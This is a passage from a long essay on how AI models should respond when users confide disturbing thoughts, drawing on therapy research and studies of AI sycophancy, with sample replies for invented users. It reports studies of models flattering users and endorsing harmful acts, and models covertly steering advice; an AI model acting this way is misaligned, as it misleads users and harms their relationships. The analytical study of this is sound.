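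Part of this criticism no longer applies, because today's assistants can follow a long story, notice a contradiction and ask about it, none of which ELIZA could do. But Weizenbaum's main objection didn't depend on how well the program worked. He believed that a person in distress needs another human being who understands from experience what it is like to suffer.

### Is it regard if nobody feels it?

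Rogers required the therapist to be "experiencing" unconditional positive regard and the client to perceive it. Whether any AI system experiences anything is an open question. If an AI confidant doesn't, it fails the first condition however kind its replies are, though it might still meet the second. The research on therapists can't settle which condition matters, because it usually measures the regard that patients or observers perceive, and human therapists who seem warm usually are.

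Early experiments suggest that knowing a listener is an AI weakens the sense of being understood without necessarily removing the relief of talking. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned an AI had written the message. In Hu and colleagues' venting experiment, by contrast, stress and loneliness fell about equally whether or not people believed the chatbot was human.

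Acceptance from a person might also be worth more than acceptance from an assistant. If the former employee tells a friend about his fantasies and the friend stays, he learns that someone who could have walked away chose not to. An assistant would have kept talking to almost anyone, so its acceptance is poor evidence that other people would accept him, though it may still help him to speak.

A therapist who says "I care about you" without meaning it is putting on a front, which violates congruence, and an assistant that says it may be doing the same. The assistant can show acceptance without claiming any feelings by keeping its tone steady after an ugly disclosure, asking a sensible question and remembering what the person said. Staying steady may be easier for a machine than for a therapist, who may have to control a look of disgust. But the assistant shouldn't become sycophantic, since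 Rogers never asked therapists to tell clients they were right.

### What a therapist has that an assistant lacks

Therapists' training and legal duties make it safer for them to respond with acceptance. They learn to judge risk partly by treating real patients while someone more experienced checks their work, and they may be legally required to protect people whom a patient seriously endangers. A current AI model can probably list the warning signs of violence as well as most therapists can, but it also has to judge what a particular person means, and it rarely finds out afterwards whether it was right.

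A therapist usually knows more about the person too. Before the former employee mentioned his fantasies, a therapist might have asked about his drinking, his family and any past violence, and would have seen how he behaves when someone contradicts him. An assistant has only what he chose to type, though that may include earlier chats.

Rogers's therapist could talk to a supervisor about the disgust that he couldn't usefully show the client. A supervisor may also notice that a therapist has grown too fond of a client to disagree with him, or is too frightened of him to ask about a weapon. An AI assistant has no supervisor to consult during a conversation. If it has just been agreeing with someone for three weeks, the company's reviewers are unlikely to notice, since nothing would flag the chat.

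The biggest practical difference between a therapist and an assistant may be that the therapist can follow up. A therapist can let a racist remark pass in the first session because more sessions will follow, and can call a client who doesn't turn up. Much of the patience therapists recommend depends on this. An assistant usually has to wait for the user to come back. If it decides to win the robbery victim's trust before answering her question, she may close the app after the first reply, believing it agreed with her.

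## Should the assistant agree, stay neutral or object?

When the robbery victim asks whether she is right to despise a whole ethnic group, an assistant can agree, disagree or stay neutral. Some people think she will reconsider only if she feels accepted, so objecting is useless or even harmful. Others think an assistant that never objects will leave people surer of their worst ideas. Both sides can cite experiments, though few involve thoughts as dark as those the three invented users confide.

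### Agreeing with a claim and validating a feeling

Researchers use "sycophancy" for many different behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts these behaviours in two ways. A model can defer to a user's position, such as a claim or an opinion, or flatter the user as a person. It can do either openly or more subtly, such as by leaving out the other side of an argument.

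If an assistant told the robbery victim that men of that group really are thieves, it would be agreeing with a claim. If it told her that anyone would be frightened after being robbed at knifepoint, it would be validating a feeling and telling the truth. Replies that could mean either, such as telling her that her reaction makes complete sense, are a problem.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from -3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Subtler ways of sparing the user's feelings, such as a reassuring tone or softened criticism, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The experts gave similar ratings to siding with a user's opinion openly and doing so through selective framing.

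The two kinds of sycophancy also seem to affect people differently. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and others in which validating language mainly made people enjoy the conversation and think well of the chatbot. Their attitudes became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts. An assistant can therefore probably be warm to the robbery victim without hardening her view, as long as it doesn't give her evidence for it.

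### How training on approval produces flattery

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with that model. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. When Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed such comparisons in 2023, they found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 89% of the experts agreed that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy.

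That may be too simple. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested SmolLM3, a small open model, at successive stages of its training. The test used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was in the wrong. In every post used, the voters had blamed the writer. The model validated the writer in 14% of its replies before it had learned to act as an assistant, 62% after it had learned to imitate example answers, and 53% after subsequent preference training.

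In this model, most of the validation came from the examples. User approval could still be the ultimate cause, because developers often use answers from older assistants as examples, and those assistants learned from people's preferences. Even then, a company that corrected only its own preference data would leave much of the flattery in place.

### An experiment on real quarrels

The best-known study of what flattery does to people is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. They first gave 11,587 messages to 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The messages were ordinary requests for advice, Reddit posts in which voters had blamed the writer, and descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a signature.

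The study measured the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or proposed, excluding unclear replies. On the requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user 39% of the time. The study reports that the models did so 48% more, which appears to mean 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87%, judging by its chart. The models sided with 51% of the Reddit writers whom voters had blamed, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

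These rates exclude the many replies that took no clear side. For the harmful acts, the typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 messages, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the total, which is still hundreds of messages.

The endorsement rarely looks like flattery. The Decoder describes a Reddit user who had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable." In an example from Stanford University (2026), a man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model told him that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

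Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns. Half talked to a model instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and half to one that disapproved of it. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, a difference of 25%. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

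The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who only imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. Belief in being right rose by 62% in one and 43% in the other, while willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% and 21%. These effects did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether people thought a human had written it. Seventy-five percent of those who read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one.

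People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain their effect.

### What the quarrel experiment leaves open

The experiment compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The disapproving model could therefore have caused the whole difference by making people more contrite, with the flattering model having no effect. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval.

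Cheng and colleagues also had to choose which humans to compare the models with, and they chose strangers who had no stake in the quarrel. Close friends might have taken the user's side more often. In a letter to the journal Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but raised questions about method. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

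*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) later supplied the neutral condition, comparing a flattering model with one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of its studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with one of the two models. Those who talked to the flattering model didn't blame the other person in the conflict more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that disapproval produced some of the effect in the original experiment, though the questions in the two studies weren't quite the same.

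Flattery may have more effect over time. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions, often about something they had done or planned that may have been unwise. Compared with people who had the neutral model, those with the flattering one became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people or become less humble about their opinions. In a separate study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one.

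Warning people about flattery doesn't seem to help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, repeated the live-conflict set-up with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to a flattering model. Some saw a banner saying that the model might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it a little less than people who saw no banner (d = -0.18 for trust in its integrity), but they were about as sure that they were right and no more willing to make amends.

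The main evidence on the other side comes from an economics paper, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for which Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an AI, and 62% of the points it raised favoured the side they already leaned towards. Even so, those who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no AI. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

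Conlon and Schwardmann think people discount the flattery and keep the information. A biased adviser who mentions one good objection may still be more useful than no adviser. When they made the model more sycophantic, so that 77% of its points supported the user, people's views no longer converged, but they didn't move apart either. People also enjoyed this version less and found it less useful, so there may be a limit to how much flattery they want.

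This is reassuring about investments, but it may not apply to the former employee. When someone describes a quarrel or a grievance against a manager, the AI hears only one side and may have no outside facts to offer. Someone who wants to feel justified may also be less likely to discount praise than someone who wants to make money.

### How often 2026 models flatter

Most researchers test models through the programming interface that developers use, while the public uses apps. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent four models the same messages about personal conflicts through both the apps and the programming interface. Across four measures of sycophancy, ChatGPT's rate was 82% in the app and 64% through the programming interface. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps, but DeepSeek was less so. These rates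 are probably too high, because the measures count validating a feeling as sycophancy, and validation can be appropriate.

Telling both people in a quarrel that they weren't at fault is harder to excuse than what the other three measures track. Klem and Peters described each quarrel to a model from one person's side and then from the other's. DeepSeek told both that they weren't at fault in 82% of cases through the programming interface and in 43% in its app.

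*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports much lower figures for real conversations. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't. Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge, and says that newer models do better.

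People who confide in an assistant are often upset, which may make the assistant more sycophantic. *SyPS* (2026) found that sycophancy depends on cues such as distress, confidence or a wish for validation, so tests that use neutral wording may underestimate it.

### Does objecting make people dig in?

The usual argument against moral pushback is that it can provoke reactance, a term the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966. When people feel someone is threatening their freedom to think or do something, they want to restore it, often by holding on to what they were told to give up. For example, a teenager whose parents forbid a boyfriend may like him more.

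Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht tested two anti-prejudice brochures on students in 2011. One told students they had to stop being prejudiced, and the other explained why they might personally value fairness. Compared with students who read neither, the first group ended up more prejudiced and the second group less. That study was small, but in a much larger one during the Covid pandemic, with 25,718 people in 89 countries, a bossy message about social distancing also provoked more defiance than a respectful one. However, neither message changed what people intended to do, compared with no message.

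Correcting a factual error is less risky than issuing a command. Wood and Porter tested corrections of 52 political claims on more than 10,000 people and found that people usually moved towards the facts, if only a little. They found almost no sign of the "backfire effect" psychologists had worried about, in which a correction makes people believe a falsehood more strongly.

Open criticism can work even on people who resent it. In experiments that Czopp, Monteith and Mark published in 2006, white participants drew stereotyped conclusions about Black men in photographs, and a partner objected. The participants disliked the partner more when the objection was harsh, but they made fewer stereotyped judgements after either kind of objection. The problem drinkers in Miller's study resisted confrontation but cut down about as much as those counselled more gently.

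Annoyance is therefore poor evidence that an objection has failed. It may still be a bigger problem for an assistant than for a partner in a laboratory, because the participants couldn't easily leave, while the robbery victim can close the app and ask a different assistant.

### Listening without arguing

The assistant may not need to argue. Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2020) ran several experiments in which people talked about a group they were prejudiced against, or imagined doing so. Some had an attentive listener who asked open questions and didn't judge, and others had an ordinary or distracted one. Across the studies, which included 952 people, those with the attentive listener reported less prejudice (d = 0.32), apparently because they came to understand their own attitude better.

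A person who feels safe may notice exceptions to her view, as Rogers would have predicted. But the researchers relied on self-reported attitudes measured soon after the conversation, and someone who has just spent ten minutes with a kind stranger may simply feel more generous towards everybody.

In deep canvassing, campaigners go from door to door, ask voters what they think about a group, and listen without judging. They then ask about a time when someone treated the voter unfairly, tell a story of their own, and invite the voter to connect the two. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla reported that a conversation of about ten minutes made voters in Miami more positive towards transgender people for at least three months.

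Later experiments by the same researchers, with 6,869 voters, helped to show that exchanging stories without judging matters. In one, canvassers who only argued in favour of unauthorised immigrants had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged stories this way, exclusionary attitudes fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. The effect was small, enough to move an average voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, but few ways of reducing prejudice have had effects that lasted that long in a field experiment.

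Canvassers aren't neutral, though. They come to the door with a cause and usually say so, but they don't condemn the voter. An assistant could ask the same questions, but it has no story of its own to exchange and shouldn't invent one. It could tell true stories about other people instead, though nobody seems to have tested whether they work as well when a machine tells them to someone like the robbery victim.

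These results are also in tension with Cheng and colleagues' finding about neutral replies. If people take neutrality as approval, listening should make prejudice worse. One explanation is that a good listener's questions lead people to examine what they think, which a bland answer doesn't do. Another is that the people in the listening studies hadn't asked for a verdict. The robbery victim has asked for one, so if the assistant answers "Am I right?" with only another question, she may well take that as a yes.

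### Arguing with evidence

The most striking results in favor of objecting come from conversations between people and AI. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their reasons. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale.

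The model could answer each person's own reasons for their belief, which a leaflet can't do. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. In a follow-up, though, the same researchers found that the effect disappeared when they stopped the model from using facts and evidence, so politeness and rapport weren't enough by themselves.

They also tried the method on antisemitic conspiracy theories, with the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The conversations weakened belief in the theories and reduced some participants' dislike of Jews. This is the closest evidence to the robbery victim's case, but a conspiracy theory contains factual claims that a model can rebut, while her dislike may rest more on fear.

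Researchers have also tried using conversations to change how people see a group. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), 658 white Americans talked to GPT-4o for five rounds. For some, it described Latin American immigrants as fellow Americans, or as both Latin American and American. These conversations loosened people's sense of "us" and "them", but didn't reliably make them more willing to help.

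*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that people became less hostile to the other political party after talking to an AI that spoke for it. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people defended their own view on a political issue while an AI argued against them. They softened their stance more (d = 0.43) and felt warmer towards their opponents (d = 0.33) than people who wrote an essay alone. Their views on three other issues didn't change.

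These participants had signed up for a study and knew they would be discussing a political or social question. None had just confided something shameful to an AI. The results show that an AI can change people's minds by disagreeing with them, but they don't show whether someone who had confided in it would then regret doing so.

### Facts, values and wishes

The robbery victim's question could contain three kinds of statement. "Most of them are criminals" is a factual claim that crime statistics or simple arithmetic could show to be false. "They don't deserve the same rights as everyone else" is a value judgment, which statistics alone can't refute. "I wish they would all leave" expresses a wish, which is neither true nor false.

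The experiments suggest treating factual claims and values differently. Evidence works best on factual claims, such as the victim's generalization from one robber to a whole group. For values, arguments alone had no effect in the canvassing experiment, while stories and questions had a small but lasting effect. People often defend a value with facts, though, so correcting the facts may weaken it indirectly.

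None of these studies tried to change a wish. The former employee isn't mistaken about anything when he wishes his manager dead. An assistant could tell him that the wish is cruel, but he probably knows that. A wish can rest on a belief he could examine, such as that the manager got rid of him out of spite. It can also express a need, such as wanting somebody to admit that he was treated badly. A question is more likely than an objection to bring out either.

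In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, flattery and validation made no difference to how readily people took in opposing information. The assistant can therefore leave out the praise that many people would advise using to soften a correction. It still has other good reasons to acknowledge the victim's fear.

### Is it the assistant's place to judge?

Objecting might be wrong even if it works. One complaint is that it is paternalistic, meaning it interferes with people for their own good without their consent. Someone who confides a thought hasn't asked for moral supervision, and adults can decide for themselves what to think.

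But disagreement leaves her free to decide, so even Mill would allow it. Flattery may respect her autonomy less, because it withholds what she needs to judge for herself. In the robbery victim's case, objecting also isn't purely for her own good, since her neighbours have to live with what she believes. The complaint has more force against an assistant that goes beyond giving a reason and pressures her, by returning to the subject in every conversation or refusing to help with a police report until she softens her views.

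A related complaint is that an assistant lacks standing, meaning the right to criticise. Adams's point about the critic's stake in the matter counts against an assistant because it has never been robbed. It also belongs to a company that may profit from long conversations, and nobody can ask the assistant to answer for its own past conduct.

However, moral standing matters more for blaming someone than for informing them. A hypocrite can still correct someone's arithmetic. An assistant needs no moral authority to tell the victim that one robbery doesn't support her conclusion, but it would need a good deal to tell her she should be ashamed of herself.

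People care who is objecting, at least in public. In 2017, the political scientist Kevin Munger published an experiment in which automated Twitter accounts criticized white men who had used a racist slur. The men used the slur less afterwards only when the account appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. An assistant may therefore influence people more than its standing justifies, which is a reason to be careful.

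The size of that influence is the most serious objection. A popular assistant may give similar opinions to a billion people, whereas a friend with an odd moral opinion affects only a few, whose other friends will disagree with him. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) argues that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. In a study of nearly 77,000 people by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), the methods that made AI more persuasive about politics also tended to make it less accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is also less reassuring at this scale. If AI brings people who lean in opposite directions closer together, it may correct their mistakes, but it may also make everyone think alike.

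An assistant can't avoid this danger by agreeing with everyone, since that is also a policy applied to a billion people. It can reduce the danger by objecting mainly where the evidence strongly favors one side, and by giving reasons that users can check. Where thoughtful people disagree, as they do about whether a private fantasy can be wrong, it can present more than one view. Some danger remains, because someone at the company still decides which questions count as open.

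The opposite complaint is that an assistant that stays neutral when it hears contempt for a group is complicit, because it has sided against people who aren't there to answer. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes a similar position. According to BBC Science Focus' *How ChatGPT*, he and his colleagues built a chatbot to encourage kinder behaviour, partly because replies to toxic language rarely have neutral effects. When a user says he saw someone overdose and told nobody, the chatbot first asks why. When he answers that drug users are all criminals, it pushes back kindly and suggests calling the emergency services.

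Whether silence is complicit depends on what it conveys or allows. In the overdose example, someone could die if the chatbot stays silent out of tact. The robbery victim could take silence as agreement and act on it when she next meets a neighbour. But the former employee hasn't asked anyone to approve of his daydream, and his manager is no worse off if an assistant doesn't condemn it. Calling that silence complicit implies that anyone who hears a bad thought must rebuke it, and few people hold their friends to that standard.

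### When to stay silent, ask, correct or disagree

It is best for the assistant to say nothing about right and wrong to the mother, because she already hates the image. She may, however, have wrongly concluded from it that only a dangerous mother could picture such a thing. The assistant should correct this factual error once it has some idea of whether she has any wish to act, because sympathy alone would leave her believing it.

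Asking a question is best when the assistant can't tell how serious someone is. The former employee might have a harmless habit, a real wish or the beginnings of a plan, and objecting wouldn't show which. Asking also keeps him talking, and the listening experiments give some reason to hope that he will reconsider on his own. If he then says the manager deserves to die and asks whether the assistant agrees, it should tell him it doesn't.

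Correction has the strongest evidence behind it, at least for plainly false claims. The assistant should address the person's own reasons, as GPT-4 did with the conspiracy theorists, and needn't mention the person's character. It should correct the robbery victim in its first reply, because she asked and may not write again. It can acknowledge her fear in a sentence without postponing its answer.

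Open disagreement about values has the weakest evidence of changing anyone's mind, so persuasion can't be the main reason for it. The assistant has better reason to disagree when the user directly asks its opinion, because it should answer honestly, or when the user wants help justifying harming or degrading someone. If the robbery victim accepts that most people in the group are innocent and still says they deserve to suffer, the assistant has no more facts to offer. It can say once, plainly, that it disagrees and why, then continue helping her deal with having been robbed.

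## What would a good reply look like, and when must it change?

When someone confides an unacceptable thought, an assistant should usually acknowledge what they said, find out what the thought means to them, answer any question they asked, add some perspective, and point to help if they need it. These rarely fit into one message. Someone who has just confessed something mostly wants to know whether the listener is repelled, and a page of advice doesn't make that clear. The order depends on the person, since the robbery victim is waiting for an answer and the former employee didn't ask for anything.

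The sample replies below are illustrations. Nobody has tested them on real users, and other wordings might work better.

### The mother

The mother has written that she keeps picturing herself dropping her daughter down the stairs, and that it horrifies her. A first reply could be: "That sounds frightening, especially when the image comes every time you carry her. Does any part of you want to do it, or is it the last thing you want?"

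Suppose she answers that it is the last thing she wants, and that she now goes downstairs sitting down, one step at a time. She is trying to protect the baby. The assistant should still ask whether she has thought of hurting herself, how she is sleeping, and whether she has heard voices or come to believe anything strange about the baby. These questions help check for suicidal feelings and postpartum psychosis.

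If nothing worrying comes up, the assistant can say: "This sounds like an intrusive thought. About half of new mothers in one study had unwanted thoughts of harming their baby on purpose, and having the thought isn't the same as wanting to act on it. I can't assess you properly, so I'd encourage you to tell your doctor or midwife. If it's hard to say aloud, you could show them what you wrote to me." The figure comes from a 2008 Canadian study by the psychologists Fairbrother and Woody. The assistant suggests showing the message because the mother may be too afraid of losing her baby to start the conversation herself.

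A flattering assistant would tell her that she is a wonderful mother who would never hurt anyone. The assistant doesn't know that, and if she were psychotic, its reply would miss it. A preachy assistant would remind her that a mother's first duty is to keep her child safe. She already believes this, which is why the image upsets her so much. An alarmed assistant would tell her to hand the baby to another adult and call an ambulance, and she might conclude that the image really is dangerous and never mention it again.

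The alarmed reply would be right if she had said that a voice was telling her the baby was evil. Someone else would then need to take the baby immediately, and she would need emergency care that night. The assistant should say so in two or three short sentences, without mentioning how common intrusive thoughts are.

### The former employee

The former employee enjoys imagining his old manager's death and says he would never act on it. An assistant could reply: "It sounds as though losing that job still hurts. When do you find yourself imagining this, and how do you feel afterwards? Has it ever felt like more than imagining?"

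The last question is easier to answer honestly because it comes with two ordinary ones. Suppose he says he imagines it mostly on Sunday evenings, feels good for ten minutes and then worse, and has never thought of really doing it. The assistant might say: "A lot of people have imagined killing someone who wronged them, so I don't think this makes you a monster. But it seems to leave you feeling worse. What do you wish your manager had said to you when you left?" That moves the conversation from the manager's death to the lost job. If he wants practical help, the assistant could help him with a job application, or with finding a therapist if the scenes are taking up more and more of his week.

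If the assistant told him that the manager deserved it and that his versions of the daydream were inventive, he would probably supply another. If it told him that fantasising about killing is wrong, it would be taking a side in a dispute that philosophers haven't settled, and he would probably stop talking before it learned whether he was dangerous. Giving him a crisis number and closing the chat would teach him that an honest account of a daydream gets the same response as a threat, so he might say nothing if the daydream ever became a plan.

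He might also ask the assistant to write the next version. It should decline, because the victim is a real man and new details would give the user more to rehearse. It can explain this without scolding him, and offer to help him write the letter he never sent to the manager.

### The robbery victim

The robbery victim asks whether she is right to despise the robber's whole ethnic group. A good reply would be, "No, I don't think you are. One man robbed you, and millions of others had nothing to do with it. But he held a knife on you, and it's normal to be frightened for a good while after that. How have you been since?"

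She may well argue back, for example that the crime figures prove her point. The assistant shouldn't deny a true figure to protect its conclusion. It can look up the statistics with her and explain what they don't show. Suppose two men in a hundred from one group had committed a robbery, compared with one in a hundred from another. The first group's rate would be twice as high, but 98 in a hundred of its men would have robbed nobody. If the assistant refused to discuss the figures, she might decide it was hiding something and look for someone who would discuss them, perhaps on a forum where everyone already agrees with her.

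The other replies fail in different ways. "Your instincts are trying to protect you, so trust them" sounds sympathetic, but she could take it as permission to fear her neighbours. "That's a racist thing to say" may be accurate, but she asked about other people, and a judgement of her gives her no reason to change her mind. If the assistant said it couldn't discuss hateful content, she would still have the belief and the fear, and no answer to her question.

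After the argument, the assistant should go back to the robbery. If she is still having nightmares or avoiding whole streets a month later, she may have PTSD, and treating it could also help with the belief.

### When the former employee mentions an address and a date

Suppose that a week later the former employee writes that his manager lives at 14 Mill Lane and will be home alone on Friday. This may be innocent if, for example, he learned the address at a staff party and wants to deliver that letter. But he already had a target and has now added a place and a time, which are among the signs that matter most to threat assessors, so it is no longer enough to ask about his Sunday evenings.

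The assistant should ask him directly: "You've told me where he lives and when he'll be alone. Are you thinking of going there to hurt him? Do you have a weapon?" A vaguer question, such as whether he is feeling all right, would let him avoid the subject without lying. Research on suicide suggests that asking about it doesn't plant the idea. There is much less evidence about violence, but this man has already raised the subject himself.

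The assistant should also stop helping with anything that could bring him closer to the manager. That includes requests that would be harmless from anyone else, such as when the last bus leaves for Mill Lane or whether a particular kind of doorbell has a camera. It should tell him plainly that it won't help with these, because a vague excuse may lead him to rephrase the request.

Then it should urge him to get help from a person: "I won't help with anything to do with going there. If you think you might act on this, call emergency services now or go to a hospital and tell them what you've told me. Is there someone who could be with you tonight?" If he has a weapon, the assistant can ask him to leave it with someone else. It shouldn't promise to keep any of this secret, since the company may decide to tell the police.

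He may reply that he was joking. The assistant can say it is glad to hear that, but it can't check whether it's true. It should keep refusing to help with the manager's whereabouts and should ask what made him look up Friday. If it returned to its earlier manner after one reassuring sentence, anyone with a real plan could get past it by typing the same sentence.

The reply should still be calm, even though alarm is now justified. He is more likely to answer a calm question than a paragraph of warnings, and if he keeps talking to someone who is trying to stop him, the manager is safer.

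### When reassurance becomes part of the disorder

The mother might return the next night and ask again whether she is dangerous. The first answer gave her information she lacked, but if she has OCD, repeating it on the fourth night could make her worse.

OCD consists of obsessions, which are unwanted thoughts, urges or images, and compulsions, which are things a person does to relieve the distress the obsessions cause. Many people with OCD experience thought-action fusion. *Obsessive Beliefs in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* describes two forms. In one, a person believes that thinking of an event makes it more likely to happen. In the other, they believe that thinking of an act is morally the same as doing it. Researchers have also linked thought-action fusion to depression, eating disorders and social anxiety.

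*Metacognitive therapy versus exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes the psychologist Adrian Wells's theory of how such beliefs keep the disorder going. If the mother believes that picturing the fall could make her cause it, she treats the picture as a warning she has to deal with, and worrying about it makes the danger feel real. A preaching reply would make this worse by reinforcing her sense that the thought is a kind of wrongdoing.

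Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion in OCD. The relief fades, and the person has to ask again. Clinicians call it accommodation when family and friends keep answering, and it tends to worsen the symptoms. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) argues that AI assistants now accommodate people in the same way. Barkhuff, who has personal experience of OCD, read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with the disorder. In 31 of them, people described compulsions involving AI, mostly asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions for them.

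Confessing is the compulsion an AI confidant is most likely to misread. Someone who confesses compulsively tells the assistant about a bad thought because keeping it to themselves feels unbearable, and they may feel the same about the next thought an hour later. An assistant that praises each confession as a brave step rewards the compulsion. Some people in Barkhuff's sample had turned to AI to stop bothering their families. One suspected that friends now thought the OCD had improved, when the compulsive behavior had only moved to ChatGPT.

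The posts can't show how often this happens or how much harm it does. They came from a forum where people discuss their OCD, one researcher coded them, and nobody measured the posters' symptoms. A few posters said that AI helped them stop spiraling. But the idea that reassurance feeds OCD is much older than chatbots, and an assistant that answers instantly at any hour makes reassurance very easy to get.

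The standard behavioural treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which the patient faces what triggers the fear and resists the compulsion. The mother might carry her daughter down the stairs, let the image come, and not ask anyone afterwards whether she is safe. If she does this often enough, she learns she can manage without reassurance. A therapist would normally plan the steps with her, starting with easier ones.

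An assistant can't replace the therapist, but it can avoid working against the treatment. On the second or third night, it could offer her company and something to do without giving her the reassurance she came for: "You've asked me this before, and I don't have anything new to add. I wonder if needing to ask again is part of what's keeping this going. Could you leave the question alone for ten minutes and see what happens to the fear? I can help you write to your doctor while we wait."

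Barkhuff suggests that assistants could decline to answer the same question repeatedly or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. But a blunt refusal can be risky. One poster had asked an AI for reassurance because she feared she would otherwise self-harm, and an assistant should address that danger before it addresses compulsions. An assistant also has to notice the repetition, which is difficult if the user opens a new chat each night and it has no memory of the others. It can't rely on the user to mention a diagnosis, because Barkhuff cites an estimate that up to 75% of American cases are undiagnosed.

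Clinicians have made the opposite mistake and treated obsessions as signs of danger. In 2009, the British psychiatrist David Veale and colleagues warned that this can harm patients. For example, a patient who fears being a danger to children tells a professional, who begins a long risk assessment or calls social services. The patient reasonably concludes that an expert shares the fear. The obsession grows stronger, and the patient may then avoid both children and doctors.

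An assistant should still ask the questions about risk, because distress isn't proof of safety. It should ask them once, properly, and again only if something has changed. If it asked the mother every night whether she wanted to hurt her baby, it would be doing her checking for her.

### Sexual attraction to children

A man may tell an assistant that he is sexually attracted to children, has never touched one and is afraid of what he might do. Beier, Nentzl and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, stress that the attraction alone is neither a crime nor a diagnosable disorder, and that not everyone who has it abuses a child. They cite estimates that 1.7% to 5% of men have some sexual interest in children, though survey results vary widely.

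A reply could be: "I'm glad you told someone. You didn't choose this attraction, but you can choose not to act on it, and there are people who can help you with this. Are you alone with any children right now, or worried that you might do something soon?" If a child may be in danger, the first priority is getting the user away from the child. Otherwise, the assistant can help him contact a specialist service.

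The assistant shouldn't try to decide whether he is attracted to children. Some people with OCD have an obsessive fear that they are, and an assistant that accepted this too readily could make the fear worse. It also shouldn't assume that he has never offended. *A Descriptive Study of the Attitudes, Characteristics and Behaviours* found that among men with a sexual interest in children, those who wanted help had 2.78 times the odds of having committed a sexual offence against a child, mainly online, compared with those who didn't. A specialist can sort out both questions.

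The best-known service is Germany's Prevention Project Dunkelfeld, which began in Berlin in 2005 and grew into a national network. *Dunkelfeld* means "dark field" and refers to offences that never reach official records. The project offers confidential treatment to people who aren't under investigation, whether or not they have offended. It doesn't try to change whom they are attracted to. Participants meet in weekly groups for about 14 months on average, and learn to accept the attraction, recognise risky situations and control what they do. Some also take drugs that reduce sexual urges.

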